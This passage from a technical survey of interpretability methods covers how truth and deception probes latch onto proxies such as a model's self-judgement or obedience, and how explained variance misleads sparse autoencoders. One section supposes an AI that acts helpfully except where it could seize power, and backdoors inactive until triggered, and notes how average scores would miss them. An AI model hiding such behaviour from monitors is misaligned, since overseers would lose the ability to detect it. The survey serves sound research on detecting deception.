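Correct labels don't always solve the problem, because a network may represent the quantity of interest imperfectly. Suppose the label is exactly the truth, with a variance of 1. The activations contain a noisy reading of the truth, with an R² of 0.5, and a separate measure of popularity, which has a correlation of 0.8 with truth in the training data. If the noise is unrelated to popularity, the best probe is 0.26 times the reading plus 0.59 times popularity, and its R² is 0.74. On new data where the correlation between popularity and truth is −0.8, the popularity term outweighs the reading, and the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

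In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) found this kind of reversal in language models. Lu had four models answer maths and film questions several times, kept the questions that got both right and wrong answers, and asked the models whether they believed each answer. Because models usually endorse their right answers, Lu compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction that tracked correctness should rank the right answers higher. Directions fitted to right versus wrong answers, without any information about the model's judgements, ranked the wrong answers higher in all eight tests of transfer between maths and films.

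Lu explains this with a simple model of activations. Let a be the vector by which correctness shifts an activation, and b the vector by which the model's own judgement shifts it. The direction from wrong, rejected answers to right, endorsed ones is 2a + 2b. Along that direction, the average score of wrong, endorsed answers minus that of right, rejected answers is

4‖b‖² − 4‖a‖².

The judgement therefore determines the ranking whenever it shifts the activation more than correctness does. This method compares average activations and doesn't maximise R², which would also account for the noise along each direction. Lu kept only answers the model was confident about, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

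The two variables sometimes disagreed in Lu's data, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines a case where they always agree in the data used to fit the probe. A prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report honestly to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally prompts, the true bit is the same as the answer the model should give, so a probe fitted only to those prompts could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game and scored probes by how well they ranked the true bit on rival prompts, with 0.5 as chance. A probe fitted only to ally prompts scored 0.006, and one fitted to both kinds scored 1.000.

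The second probe found the truth in the same activations, so the score of 0.006 doesn't establish that the model had learned to hide it. That probe had about twice as many training examples, though, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. A tie also doesn't always lead to a low score. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer every time, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on the truth.

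Results are also mixed in more natural tests. The stress tests by von Klinski and colleagues included models playing characters such as a flat-earther. One probe reads the model's activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". On Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 0.901 when the false answers came from these characters and the true ones from the ordinary assistant, so that the instructions alone revealed which answers were false. The same probe scored 0.328 when both kinds of answer came under the character's instructions.

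### Probes that carried over to new data

Some probes carry over to new tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically transformed statements and question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that, with some exceptions, probes failed on new tasks. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single universal probe for deception improved the ranking score by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108.

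A direction that carries over to a new topic isn't a proxy that works on only one topic, but it can still be a proxy that accompanies truth everywhere. In Lu's experiments, the direction for the model's own judgement carried over between maths and films more reliably than the direction for correctness. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* repeats Marks and Tegmark's warning about popular belief.

An ordinary probe that predicts whether an answer is right can use the answer's length or style as a proxy. Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove these proxies from the training data by adding "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Every answer appears equally often with an accurate and an inaccurate word, so its length alone doesn't predict whether the word is accurate. They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA and two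 other datasets. The table gives ranking scores.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | Balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | Balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

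On Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe did better than the balanced probe on TriviaQA, where it was trained, and worse on both new datasets, as one would expect if it relied partly on proxies specific to TriviaQA. But the balanced probe reads the activation at the added word, so the change of position may explain some of the difference. The balancing also doesn't completely remove length as a proxy. If 70% of long answers are right, then "True" is accurate after 70% of them, and a non-linear probe like this one could combine the word with the length to predict whether the word is accurate.

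### Agreement between labellers

Errors that labellers share inflate the estimated reliability. In the worked example, suppose two labellers share the same B but make separate random errors. Their labels correlate at (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, but the true reliability is 0.50. After the correction for attenuation, the feature Q + B scores 1.00 and Q scores 0.67, although Q should score higher.

Averaging more labellers increases the advantage of Q + B. The random errors cancel, so the average approaches Q + B and the difference between the two features' R² values grows from 0.25 to 0.33. Two accountants adding up a patient's bills would agree almost perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show how sick the patient is.

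### A second label with different errors

A second label helps if its systematic errors have a different source. Suppose a new label has the same variances as the first, but its B is unrelated to the first label's B. The feature Q + B, learned from the first label, has an R² of 0.33 against the new label. Q alone has an R² of 0.50, so R² now ranks the two features correctly.

With these variances, the new label favours Q as long as the two sets of systematic errors correlate at less than about 0.45. Training on the average of the two labels is less effective than using the second to choose between features, because the best feature for the average still contains half of each error. Its R² against Q is 0.80, up from 0.67.

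A label whose errors really are different is hard to find. For example, costs and diagnoses both depend on access to doctors. In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that deceives them all.

### A few trusted labels

A small number of accurate labels can be enough to choose between Q and Q + B. Against 100 error-free labels, Q would get an R² of 1.00 and Q + B about 0.67, with a standard error of roughly 0.05. If the representation contains Q and B separately, a researcher can also refit the readout on the trusted labels, which gives Q a coefficient of 1 and B a coefficient of 0. Refitting won't work if the network has kept only the sum.

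The trusted labels must include items that the ordinary labellers get wrong. On the easy items that people label most reliably, B is close to zero, so both features get the same score. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person plan an attempt to fool the camera and then label the resulting video, since that person knows what happened. A reporter that copied an ordinary viewer would then score worse. A reporter that reasoned like a very thorough human could still match every label, but it would fail on tampering that no human could understand.

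### Varying Q and B independently

If the labels are correct, collecting data in which truth and a proxy vary independently can work well. In the example with the noisy reading of truth, making popularity unrelated to truth reduces popularity's weight in the best probe to zero. R² falls from 0.74 to 0.50 on the training data, but it stays at 0.50 on new data however popularity changes.

Making Q and B independent doesn't help if the error is in the label. They were already uncorrelated in the worked example, and training still favored their sum. The researcher has to correct the labels or keep B constant, for instance by choosing statements that all sound equally familiar. When B is constant, tracking it doesn't raise R², and Q alone reaches the highest possible value, 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

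Either approach requires knowing what the proxy is. Von Klinski and colleagues had identified obedience as one, and the probe they trained not to track it scored 0.976 on the role-playing test in which both kinds of answer appear under the character's instructions. But a probe can pass tests for known proxies and still fail another test. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on tests where truth conflicted with likelihood, a character's beliefs or instructions, yet it scored 0.171 on the role-playing test. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other proxies they haven't identified.

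## Variance in activations and importance to the model

Training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations avoids labelling errors, but the directions with the most variance count most towards the score. Variance therefore becomes a proxy for whatever the researcher wants the autoencoder's code to keep, such as the features the network uses or the information a user needs. Two features that matter equally to a network can differ tenfold in variance.

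### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining 27 digits were noise. Each property had its own output, and the networks computed both perfectly on new lists.

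In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues then predicted the activations in the last hidden layer from each property in turn. The easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The two properties are independent, so these shares don't overlap.

The network uses the hard property despite its low share of the variance. Moving the activations along the direction for the hard property reversed the network's answers about that property, and didn't change its answers about the easy one unless the move was extremely large. The direction for the easy property worked the same way. Reversing the answers about the hard property took a smaller move, because the activations for "odd" and "even" lie closer together.

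In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters that differ only in the easy property. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still output the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. It stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Training a network on more easy properties pushed the hard one into even later components. A linear autoencoder with two latents, trained to maximise explained variance, would therefore lose the hard property, which is half of what this network computes.

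The difference in variance can also affect classifiers later trained on the activations. In another test, the easy and hard properties predicted a new label equally well. When both were highly predictive, classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. So even with correct labels, a classifier can rely more on a high-variance proxy than on an equally accurate low-variance feature.

### Where the difference comes from

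Networks learn the easy property first, and the share of variance it explains keeps growing long after they have learned it, especially while they are learning the hard one. To test whether the easy property explains more variance because it is learned first, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard property alone before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy property still explained more variance.

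The other cause is that a network can compute a hard property in several ways. For example, to determine whether exactly one of two digits is 1, one network might compute "at least one is 1" and "both are 1", then subtract. Another might compute "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", then add. Each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations, and a regression on the final answer leaves much of their variance unexplained.

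Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a regression on all 16 possible patterns of the four relevant digits, which captures anything a network could compute from those digits alone. A large gap remained when the networks learned both properties together. When they learned the hard property first, the gap disappeared, and for some hard properties it slightly reversed. So the two causes together account for most of the difference.

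Properties present in 10% of the lists also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common properties earlier because they are trained on more examples of them, but part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that moves the activation by a distance d on a share p of inputs contributes a variance of p(1 − p)d². If d is the same for both properties, this is 0.25d² for the common one and 0.09d² for the rare one.

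No general correction exists for these effects, because they vary with the network and the training method. In transformers, features that had to be output earlier accounted for more of the variance. In ResNets, a type of image network, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour first. In the small networks, the hard property ended up accounting for slightly more variance than the easy one when training used the common algorithm Adam and a moderate amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

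### Whether to call this a bias

One could object that the network isn't biased, since the features do differ in how the network computes them, and these differences affect things like how large a disturbance it takes to change an answer. Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy for this objection, but they are mainly concerned that researchers can draw biased conclusions, whether or not the word suits the network. Variance may be the right measure for someone studying robustness to disturbances, but it is a poor guide for someone who wants a list of everything the network computes.

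Giving all directions equal attention would mean studying many that don't matter. The small network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour. Experiments that alter activations can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose which features to alter, so they may never test a feature that those methods miss. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that researchers can notice when the features they have found don't explain all of it. Such a description is easy to produce for a network with two outputs, but much harder for a language model.

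### Pixel variance and object recognition

The same problem affects autoencoders that reconstruct images. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split the pixel data of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, by variance. A classifier that received only the highest-variance directions, which together explain 90% of the variance, identified 45% of new images correctly. One that received only the lowest-variance directions, which explain 20%, identified 55%, even though it lacked the directions that explain the other 80%. The two sets overlap, since their shares add up to more than 100%.

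A large area of sky or grass affects many pixels, so an autoencoder can reduce its error a lot by getting the background roughly right, while the details that distinguish one animal from another may affect only a few pixels. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a linear network, the same K-dimensional code is best for both reconstruction and classification only if the K main directions of variation in the images match those in the labels. On images without backgrounds, the two goals matched well even for codes a fifth as wide as the input, but on TinyImageNet the match improved only in proportion to the width of the code.

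Autoencoders also learn the low-variance directions last. In the simplest linear case, gradient descent reduces the error along each direction at a rate proportional to that direction's variance, so a direction with a variance of 1 takes 100 times as long to learn as one with a variance of 100. Reconstructions can therefore look good long before the code contains the information a classifier needs.

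Even fully trained autoencoders with the same reconstruction error can differ widely in recognition accuracy, which ranged from 50% to almost 90% on a ten-class task. Balestriero and LeCun show that training the network to fill in hidden parts of each image can improve accuracy, but adding Gaussian noise doesn't. How much masking helps depends on the dataset and on the size and shape of the hidden parts.

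### One direction with almost all the variance

Variance can be distributed much more unevenly in a language model's activations than in photographs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan examine the extremely large values that many models produce in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Early layers create these values, which cause later layers to attend to those tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

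Such a direction can hide large errors elsewhere. Split an SAE's error e into a part e₁ along the first component and a part e₂ perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖e‖² = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖².

The total variance T splits in the same way into T₁ and T₂. Writing w for the first component's share, T₁/T, and averaging over activations gives

FVU(total) = w × FVU(first component) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest).

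SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, since even a small relative error there would add a lot to the loss. The first term is then close to zero, so

FVU(rest) ≈ FVU(total) / (1 − w).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037. Dividing the FVU by 1 − w, which is 0.00112, gives 0.33, so about a third of the remaining variance is unexplained, as noted earlier. The table lists the variance explained by SAEs with up to 64 active latents for five of the models.

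| Model | First component's share of variance | Explained variance, whole activation | Explained variance, rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 85.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 74.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 78.3% |

The Qwen SAE scores highest on the whole activation and lowest on the rest. The Gemma SAE scores lowest on the whole activation but second highest on the rest.

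The first component matters to the model. When Delisle and Tan fixed Qwen's activations at their average along this direction, the model's loss in predicting text rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same to the second component had almost no effect. But the first component carries little information about the text. On four text-classification tasks, probes averaged 86.2% accuracy using Qwen's full activations, 86.3% without the first component, and 38.7% with the first component alone.

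In GPT-2, the first component seems to mainly encode position in the text. Fixing it at its overall average raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73. Fixing it at its average for each position left the loss at 3.93, even though the component then carried no information about which words were in the text. In this case, variance helped identify what the model depends on, but not where it stores information about the text.

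### Why important latents differ between training runs

Researchers often measure a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points, then checked whether the 50 most important latents in one had close matches in another. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 had no match. Of 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match.

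An SAE can reconstruct one direction in many ways. Let v be the first component's direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. One latent could point along 0.2v + 0.98u and another along 0.2v − 0.98u. To reconstruct 10v, the SAE sets both latents to 25, so the v parts add up to 10v and the u parts cancel. Any other direction perpendicular to v would work equally well, so another training run can use a different pair and get the same explained variance.

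Setting one of these latents to zero leaves an error of length 25 (squared error 625), but setting both to zero leaves an error of length 10 (squared error 100). Each latent therefore seems very important when tested alone, mostly because removing it leaves the other's u part uncancelled.

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each important latent's contribution that is perpendicular to the first component. Removing it left the reconstruction of that component unchanged, but in four models it caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

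They also added a penalty on the size of the latents' activations. In the example, the pair has a total activation of 50, while one latent pointing straight along v would need only 10, so the penalty favours the single latent. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top-50 latents with a match in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%. The reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%, so explained variance could not have been used to distinguish the reproducible latents from the others.

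### Training without the first component

Delisle and Tan recommend subtracting the first component from the activations, training the SAE on what remains, and adding the component back to the reconstruction. In the models where the important latents had been less reproducible than average, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Reconstruction of the rest of the activation also improved, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the first component. The new method stores one extra number, the coordinate along that component, so Delisle and Tan also tested it with 63 active latents to compensate. Qwen retained 99.4% of its improvement, and three other models retained between 68% and 80%. Substituting the SAE's reconstruction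 for Qwen's activations also damaged the model's predictions 44% less with the new method.

The better latents were sometimes more useful for changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by editing five of the 50 most important latents. Success rose from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B. It rose only to 2.0% in Qwen, and Gemma-2-2B succeeded about 64% of the time with either kind of SAE. Probes on 20 latents predicted labels about equally well before and after the change, with average differences below one percentage point. Across all latents, not only the important ones, the share with a match in another run stayed between 44% and 68%.

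For an SAE that already exists, it's enough to exclude latents partly aligned with the first component from the importance ranking. This removes less than 4% of the active latents, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 have matches in other runs.

Some SAEs don't have this problem. In Pythia-1.4B's final layer, the first component accounts for only 11% of the variance, and the important latents were already reproducible. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%. Several published sets of SAEs use normalised activations or exclude special tokens, and for most of these the total FVU is close to the FVU outside the first component.

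### Rare inputs

Massive activations are rare, occurring on 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2, but so large that they dominate the explained-variance score. Most other rare features barely affect it. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000 and, when active, contributes a squared length ten times the average squared distance from the mean. It accounts for about 0.01% of the variance, so an SAE could omit it and still explain 99.99%.

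This matters if the rare inputs are the dangerous ones. An AI system might act as a helpful assistant except in the few situations where it could seize power. The explanation "it acts as a helpful assistant" would then predict its behaviour almost perfectly on average but fail in the cases that matter most. Researchers first debated this objection about another score, the share of a model's loss that an explanation accounts for, but it applies equally to any average over ordinary inputs.

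One reply is that the score can still measure progress, because explaining most of a language model's loss in terms that people understand would be a major achievement even if it didn't guarantee safety. Another is that a system waiting for a chance to seize power would have to keep checking for one, so a detailed explanation of its internal workings that covered 99.9% of the loss on ordinary text would probably have to include the check. Researchers could also use an explanation of normal behaviour as a baseline and treat any input on which it fails as suspicious.

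The argument from constant checking is weaker for explained variance. If the check returns "no" on every ordinary input, it may add the same vector to the activation each time. That vector is part of the mean activation, which explained variance ignores. The evidence the check uses would vary between inputs, but its variance could be small. The argument also fails for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour someone trained into the model, if its mechanism does nothing until a particular trigger appears.

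Using the explanation as a baseline means checking the error on each input separately instead of averaging it. This works only if the rare behaviour produces an unusual error, and a low-variance change in the activation might not produce one.

### Giving every direction the same variance

*Whitening* rescales activations so that every principal component has a variance of 1. If eᵢ is the error along component i and vᵢ is that component's variance, the squared error in whitened units is

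Σ eᵢ² / vᵢ.

Averaged over inputs, this is the sum of the components' separate FVUs. In the earlier example of an activation with a variance of 99 for topic and 1 for truth, omitting either would now increase this sum by the same amount. The method treats all components as equally important, so a component that contains only noise counts as much as truth.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, whitening lowered explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794 but raised the average accuracy of single-latent probes from 75.4% to 80.9%. Scores on two tests of how well latents separate different concepts did not change significantly. For SAEs with a penalty on activation size, whitening lowered explained variance by a similar amount and improved both probe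 accuracy and the separation scores.

These results are weaker evidence for weighting all directions equally than they appear. Sarawatula and Klindt trained the SAEs on whitened activations but converted each reconstruction back to the original units before calculating the error, so high-variance directions still counted more in the loss. The improvement may come from easier training, or from applying the activation penalty in whitened units. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may waste some of the code on noise, which could explain why the language models predicted text slightly less well from the reconstructions.

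Delisle and Tan also compared whitening with removing the first component. On Qwen, whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39.4%, and removing the component reduced it by 37.6%. The model's loss with the reconstructed activations fell from 2.505 to 2.465 under both methods. Yet whitening multiplied the total FVU by 2.4, so a researcher who relied on total explained variance would have rejected an improvement. On GPT-2, whitening slightly reduced the error outside the first component but increased the model's loss from 4.114 to 4.136, so reducing that error doesn't always lower the loss.

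### Removing directions or tokens

Removing the first component and restoring it exactly makes sense if the model depends on it but the researcher doesn't need latents to explain it. That is reasonable for massive activations, but it would be a mistake for the network that outputs two properties of binary digits. The first component there represents the easy property, so an SAE trained without it would have no latent for half of what the network outputs. The rest of the activation is also still weighted by variance, so the SAE can miss a hard or rare feature there and represent an easy or common one instead.

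Researchers sometimes remove the tokens with massive activations from the training data instead. This assumes the SAE won't have to handle those tokens later. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE this way and used it on all tokens, its total FVU was 3.53, far worse than predicting the mean. The model's loss rose to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an ordinary SAE. On the tokens without massive activations, it reconstructed activations slightly better than the ordinary SAE did.

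### Weighting errors by their effect on the output

An error could instead count according to how much it changes the model's predictions. For a small error e, the change in the output probabilities is approximately proportional to

eᵀHe,

where the matrix H describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose a squared error of 1 along the topic direction costs 0.01, and the same error along the truth direction costs 4. Omitting topic, with its variance of 99, would then cost 0.99, and omitting truth, with its variance of 1, would cost 4. An autoencoder with room for one of them would keep truth.

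Sarawatula and Klindt propose a direct version of this, which replaces the reconstruction error with the language model's loss when the model runs on the reconstructed activations. They leave the idea for future work.

This approach assumes that a feature matters only if it affects the output on the training text. It would give the first component of Qwen a very large weight, since fixing that component at its average more than triples the loss. It would give no weight to something the model represents but doesn't use on that text, such as a fact it encodes but never outputs. Rare inputs would still count little in the average. Many different activations can also produce the same predictions, so an SAE trained only on the output might learn reconstructions that preserve the model's predictions but don't resemble the original activations. Keeping an ordinary reconstruction error term in the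 loss would limit this.

### Weighting errors by what a user wants to predict

A user who wants to read particular information from the activations can weight reconstruction errors by how much they interfere with reading it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) fits the same regularised linear probes to the original activations and to the reconstructions, and penalises differences between their predictions. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions with the same squared error and number of active latents can preserve different information, so that each is better than the other for predicting some label.

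Caring equally about every possible label doesn't change which directions to keep first. In a simplified version without sparsity, Deshpande shows that omitting a direction with variance s costs

(s / (s + λ))²,

where λ is the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights. The cost always increases with s, so the order is the same as in PCA, although the differences are smaller. With λ = 1, omitting topic costs 0.98 and omitting truth costs 0.25, a ratio of about 4 instead of 99. If the user says that labels related to truth matter more than 4 times as much as those related to topic, the best one-dimensional code switches to truth. This simple rule applies when the chosen labels line up with the principal components.

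On synthetic data, an SAE trained with such a preference reduced the typical error in predicting the chosen kind of label by 25.3% and reconstructed the data about as well as an ordinary SAE. On GPT-2, Deshpande gave all labels equal weight, and the differences between the probes' predictions fell by 10.6% to 11.4% in three training runs with almost no change in reconstruction error. However, the model did worse on one language task when it used the new reconstructions, and on Pythia, probes restricted to a few latents didn't improve.

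## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction and the recovery of true features

An autoencoder can keep all the information a user needs in latents that don't match any feature. For example, two latents can perfectly reconstruct a direction that neither points along. Researchers hope that forcing the code to be sparse will rule out such solutions.

### The objective

An SAE turns an activation x into a vector of latent values a, and then into a reconstruction x̂:

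a = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c), x̂ = W_dec a + b.

The function σ sets most of the values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and researchers call the set of columns the *dictionary*. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(a),

where S(a) is a penalty on activity, such as the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty). Some designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k largest values on each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

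An SAE's *L0* is the average number of active latents per input, and its *width* is the total number of latents. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the SAE with the lower error at a given L0. On a fixed dataset, this is the same as preferring the one with the higher explained variance.

The *superposition hypothesis* is the reason for using more latents than the activation has coordinates. A 2,000-dimensional space can hold at most 2,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. A network could use these to represent many thousands of features, provided only a few are active at once. Each activation would then be a sum of a few feature directions, which the SAE is meant to find.

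Sparsity should help an SAE recover the true features. If one latent points halfway between two features and another points along their difference, the SAE needs both latents to reconstruct the first feature when it occurs alone. It would need only one latent if that latent pointed along the feature itself, so a limit on L0 favours the correct direction. This argument assumes that the SAE has a latent for every feature and can activate as many latents as there are active features.

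### One latent for a parent and a child

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study what happens when the SAE is too narrow. In their simplest case, the activations contain two features with perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, and the SAE has one latent. The second feature is a child of the first, meaning that it occurs only when the first does, just as a text that mentions a poodle also mentions a dog. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, and the activations are zero on the remaining 60%.

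A latent along f₁ reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child, so its average squared error is 0.1. Now tilt the latent by an angle θ towards the child, so that its direction is l = cos θ f₁ + sin θ f₂. If the SAE rebuilds x as (l·x)l, the average error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

For a small tilt θ, the first term grows in proportion to θ² and the second falls in proportion to θ, so tilting slightly always lowers the error. The error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2/3, or θ is about 17 degrees.

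| Direction of the latent | Error, parent alone | Error, parent with child | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| f₁ + 0.30f₂ | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 |

The latent with the lowest error mixes both features, which Chanin and colleagues call *feature hedging*. Squared error penalises one large miss more than several small ones, so a latent that reconstructs every input slightly wrong can have a lower total error than one that reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child. If the child f₂ accompanied the parent f₁ on 30% of inputs and the parent occurred alone on 10%, the best direction would be f₁ + 0.85f₂, and tilting the latent from f₁ to that direction would reduce the error from 0.30 to 0.05.

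They also trained single-latent SAEs on such data. When the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on another 5%, the formula gives the latent a child component 0.24 times as large as its parent component. In the trained latent, the ratio was about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove the child component. The child occurs only when the latent is already active, so including it doesn't make the latent active more often.

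This can also happen when the features aren't parent and child. When the second feature was merely more likely if the first was present, the latent still included some of it, though a strong enough L1 penalty could prevent this. When the second feature was *less* likely if the first was present, the latent included a negative component of it, and the penalty didn't help. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the bias b learned the missing feature at a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs that contained it.

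Adding a second latent solves the problem for features that are only correlated, but for a parent and child feature it can cause a different problem, *feature absorption*. A latent for American cities might stay inactive on "New York" because a latent for New York fires there and its direction already includes the "American city" direction. The SAE then uses one fewer active latent, but the general latent misses an arbitrary set of American cities. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in wider SAEs, while hedging comes from squared error and gets worse in narrower ones.

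To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, added 64 new latents and continued training. If the old latents had been partly representing features that had no latent of their own, they should change along the directions of the new latents. They changed more along these directions than along random ones at every width from 128 to 65,536, although the effect was much smaller in the wider SAEs. Random directions are a lenient comparison, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Some of the excess could come from old and new latents sharing those high-variance directions.

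### Too few active latents

A wide SAE can also mix features if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a dataset with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features' occurrences were randomly correlated, and an average of 11 were active at once. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on this dataset.

The SAE learned all 50 features at an L0 of 11, but at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built a correct SAE by hand from the true directions and limited it to the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The correct SAE did worse at every L0 below 11, so anyone choosing between these SAEs by the usual plot of error against L0 would reject it.

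The handmade SAE had no bias term, which may explain a little of the gap. Each of its reconstructions is missing about six of the 50 features, and a bias that supplied their average would lower the error by roughly an eighth, to about 4.3. Most of the trained SAE's advantage must therefore come from its mixed latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Their proof is for an SAE with perpendicular features, no bias terms and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. It requires some inputs to have more active features than the SAE can use. On such an input, some feature i has an active latent while another active feature, j, is left out. Let their magnitudes be mᵢ and mⱼ, and tilt latent i slightly towards j, so that its direction is (fᵢ + εfⱼ)/√(1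 + ε²). The error in the plane of the two features becomes

(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²),

which has a slope of −2mᵢmⱼ at ε = 0. On inputs where j is absent, or has its own active latent, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to ε².

Suppose mᵢ = 3 and mⱼ = 2. On a crowded input, which contains both features, the correct latent leaves an error of 4. A tilt of ε = 0.1 reduces this error by 1.14 but adds 0.09 to the error on an input that contains only feature i. A tilt of 0.01 reduces the first error by 0.12 and adds 0.0009 to the second. The ratio of reduction to increase rises from about 13 to over 130, and it keeps rising as the tilt shrinks, so some small tilt lowers the average error however rare crowded inputs are.

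The formula predicts a positive mixture whenever there is room for only one of two features, even if they are uncorrelated. However, in experiments on a dataset with five features, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the slope changes sign for negatively correlated features, but this doesn't follow from the formula, since both magnitudes are positive. A likelier explanation is that the trained SAEs had a bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input. The latents can then reduce the error only by predicting departures from that average. If feature i makes feature j less likely, the departure is negative when i is active.

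Negative components could be common in language, because most topics make most other topics less likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry with a small negative Harry Potter component.

### Finding the right L0

Setting L0 too high also causes errors. At an L0 of 18, the SAE learned many of the 50 features correctly but mixed others. This mistake was easier to fix during training than setting L0 too low. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the right features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

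In a language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions will be more alike. They therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents and look for the L0 where this average is lowest. On the 50-feature data, the minimum was at an L0 of 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried the test on SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes restricted to a few latents were most accurate near that L0. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. On one layer of Gemma, however, similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, with its minimum somewhere in that range. They recommend the test mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

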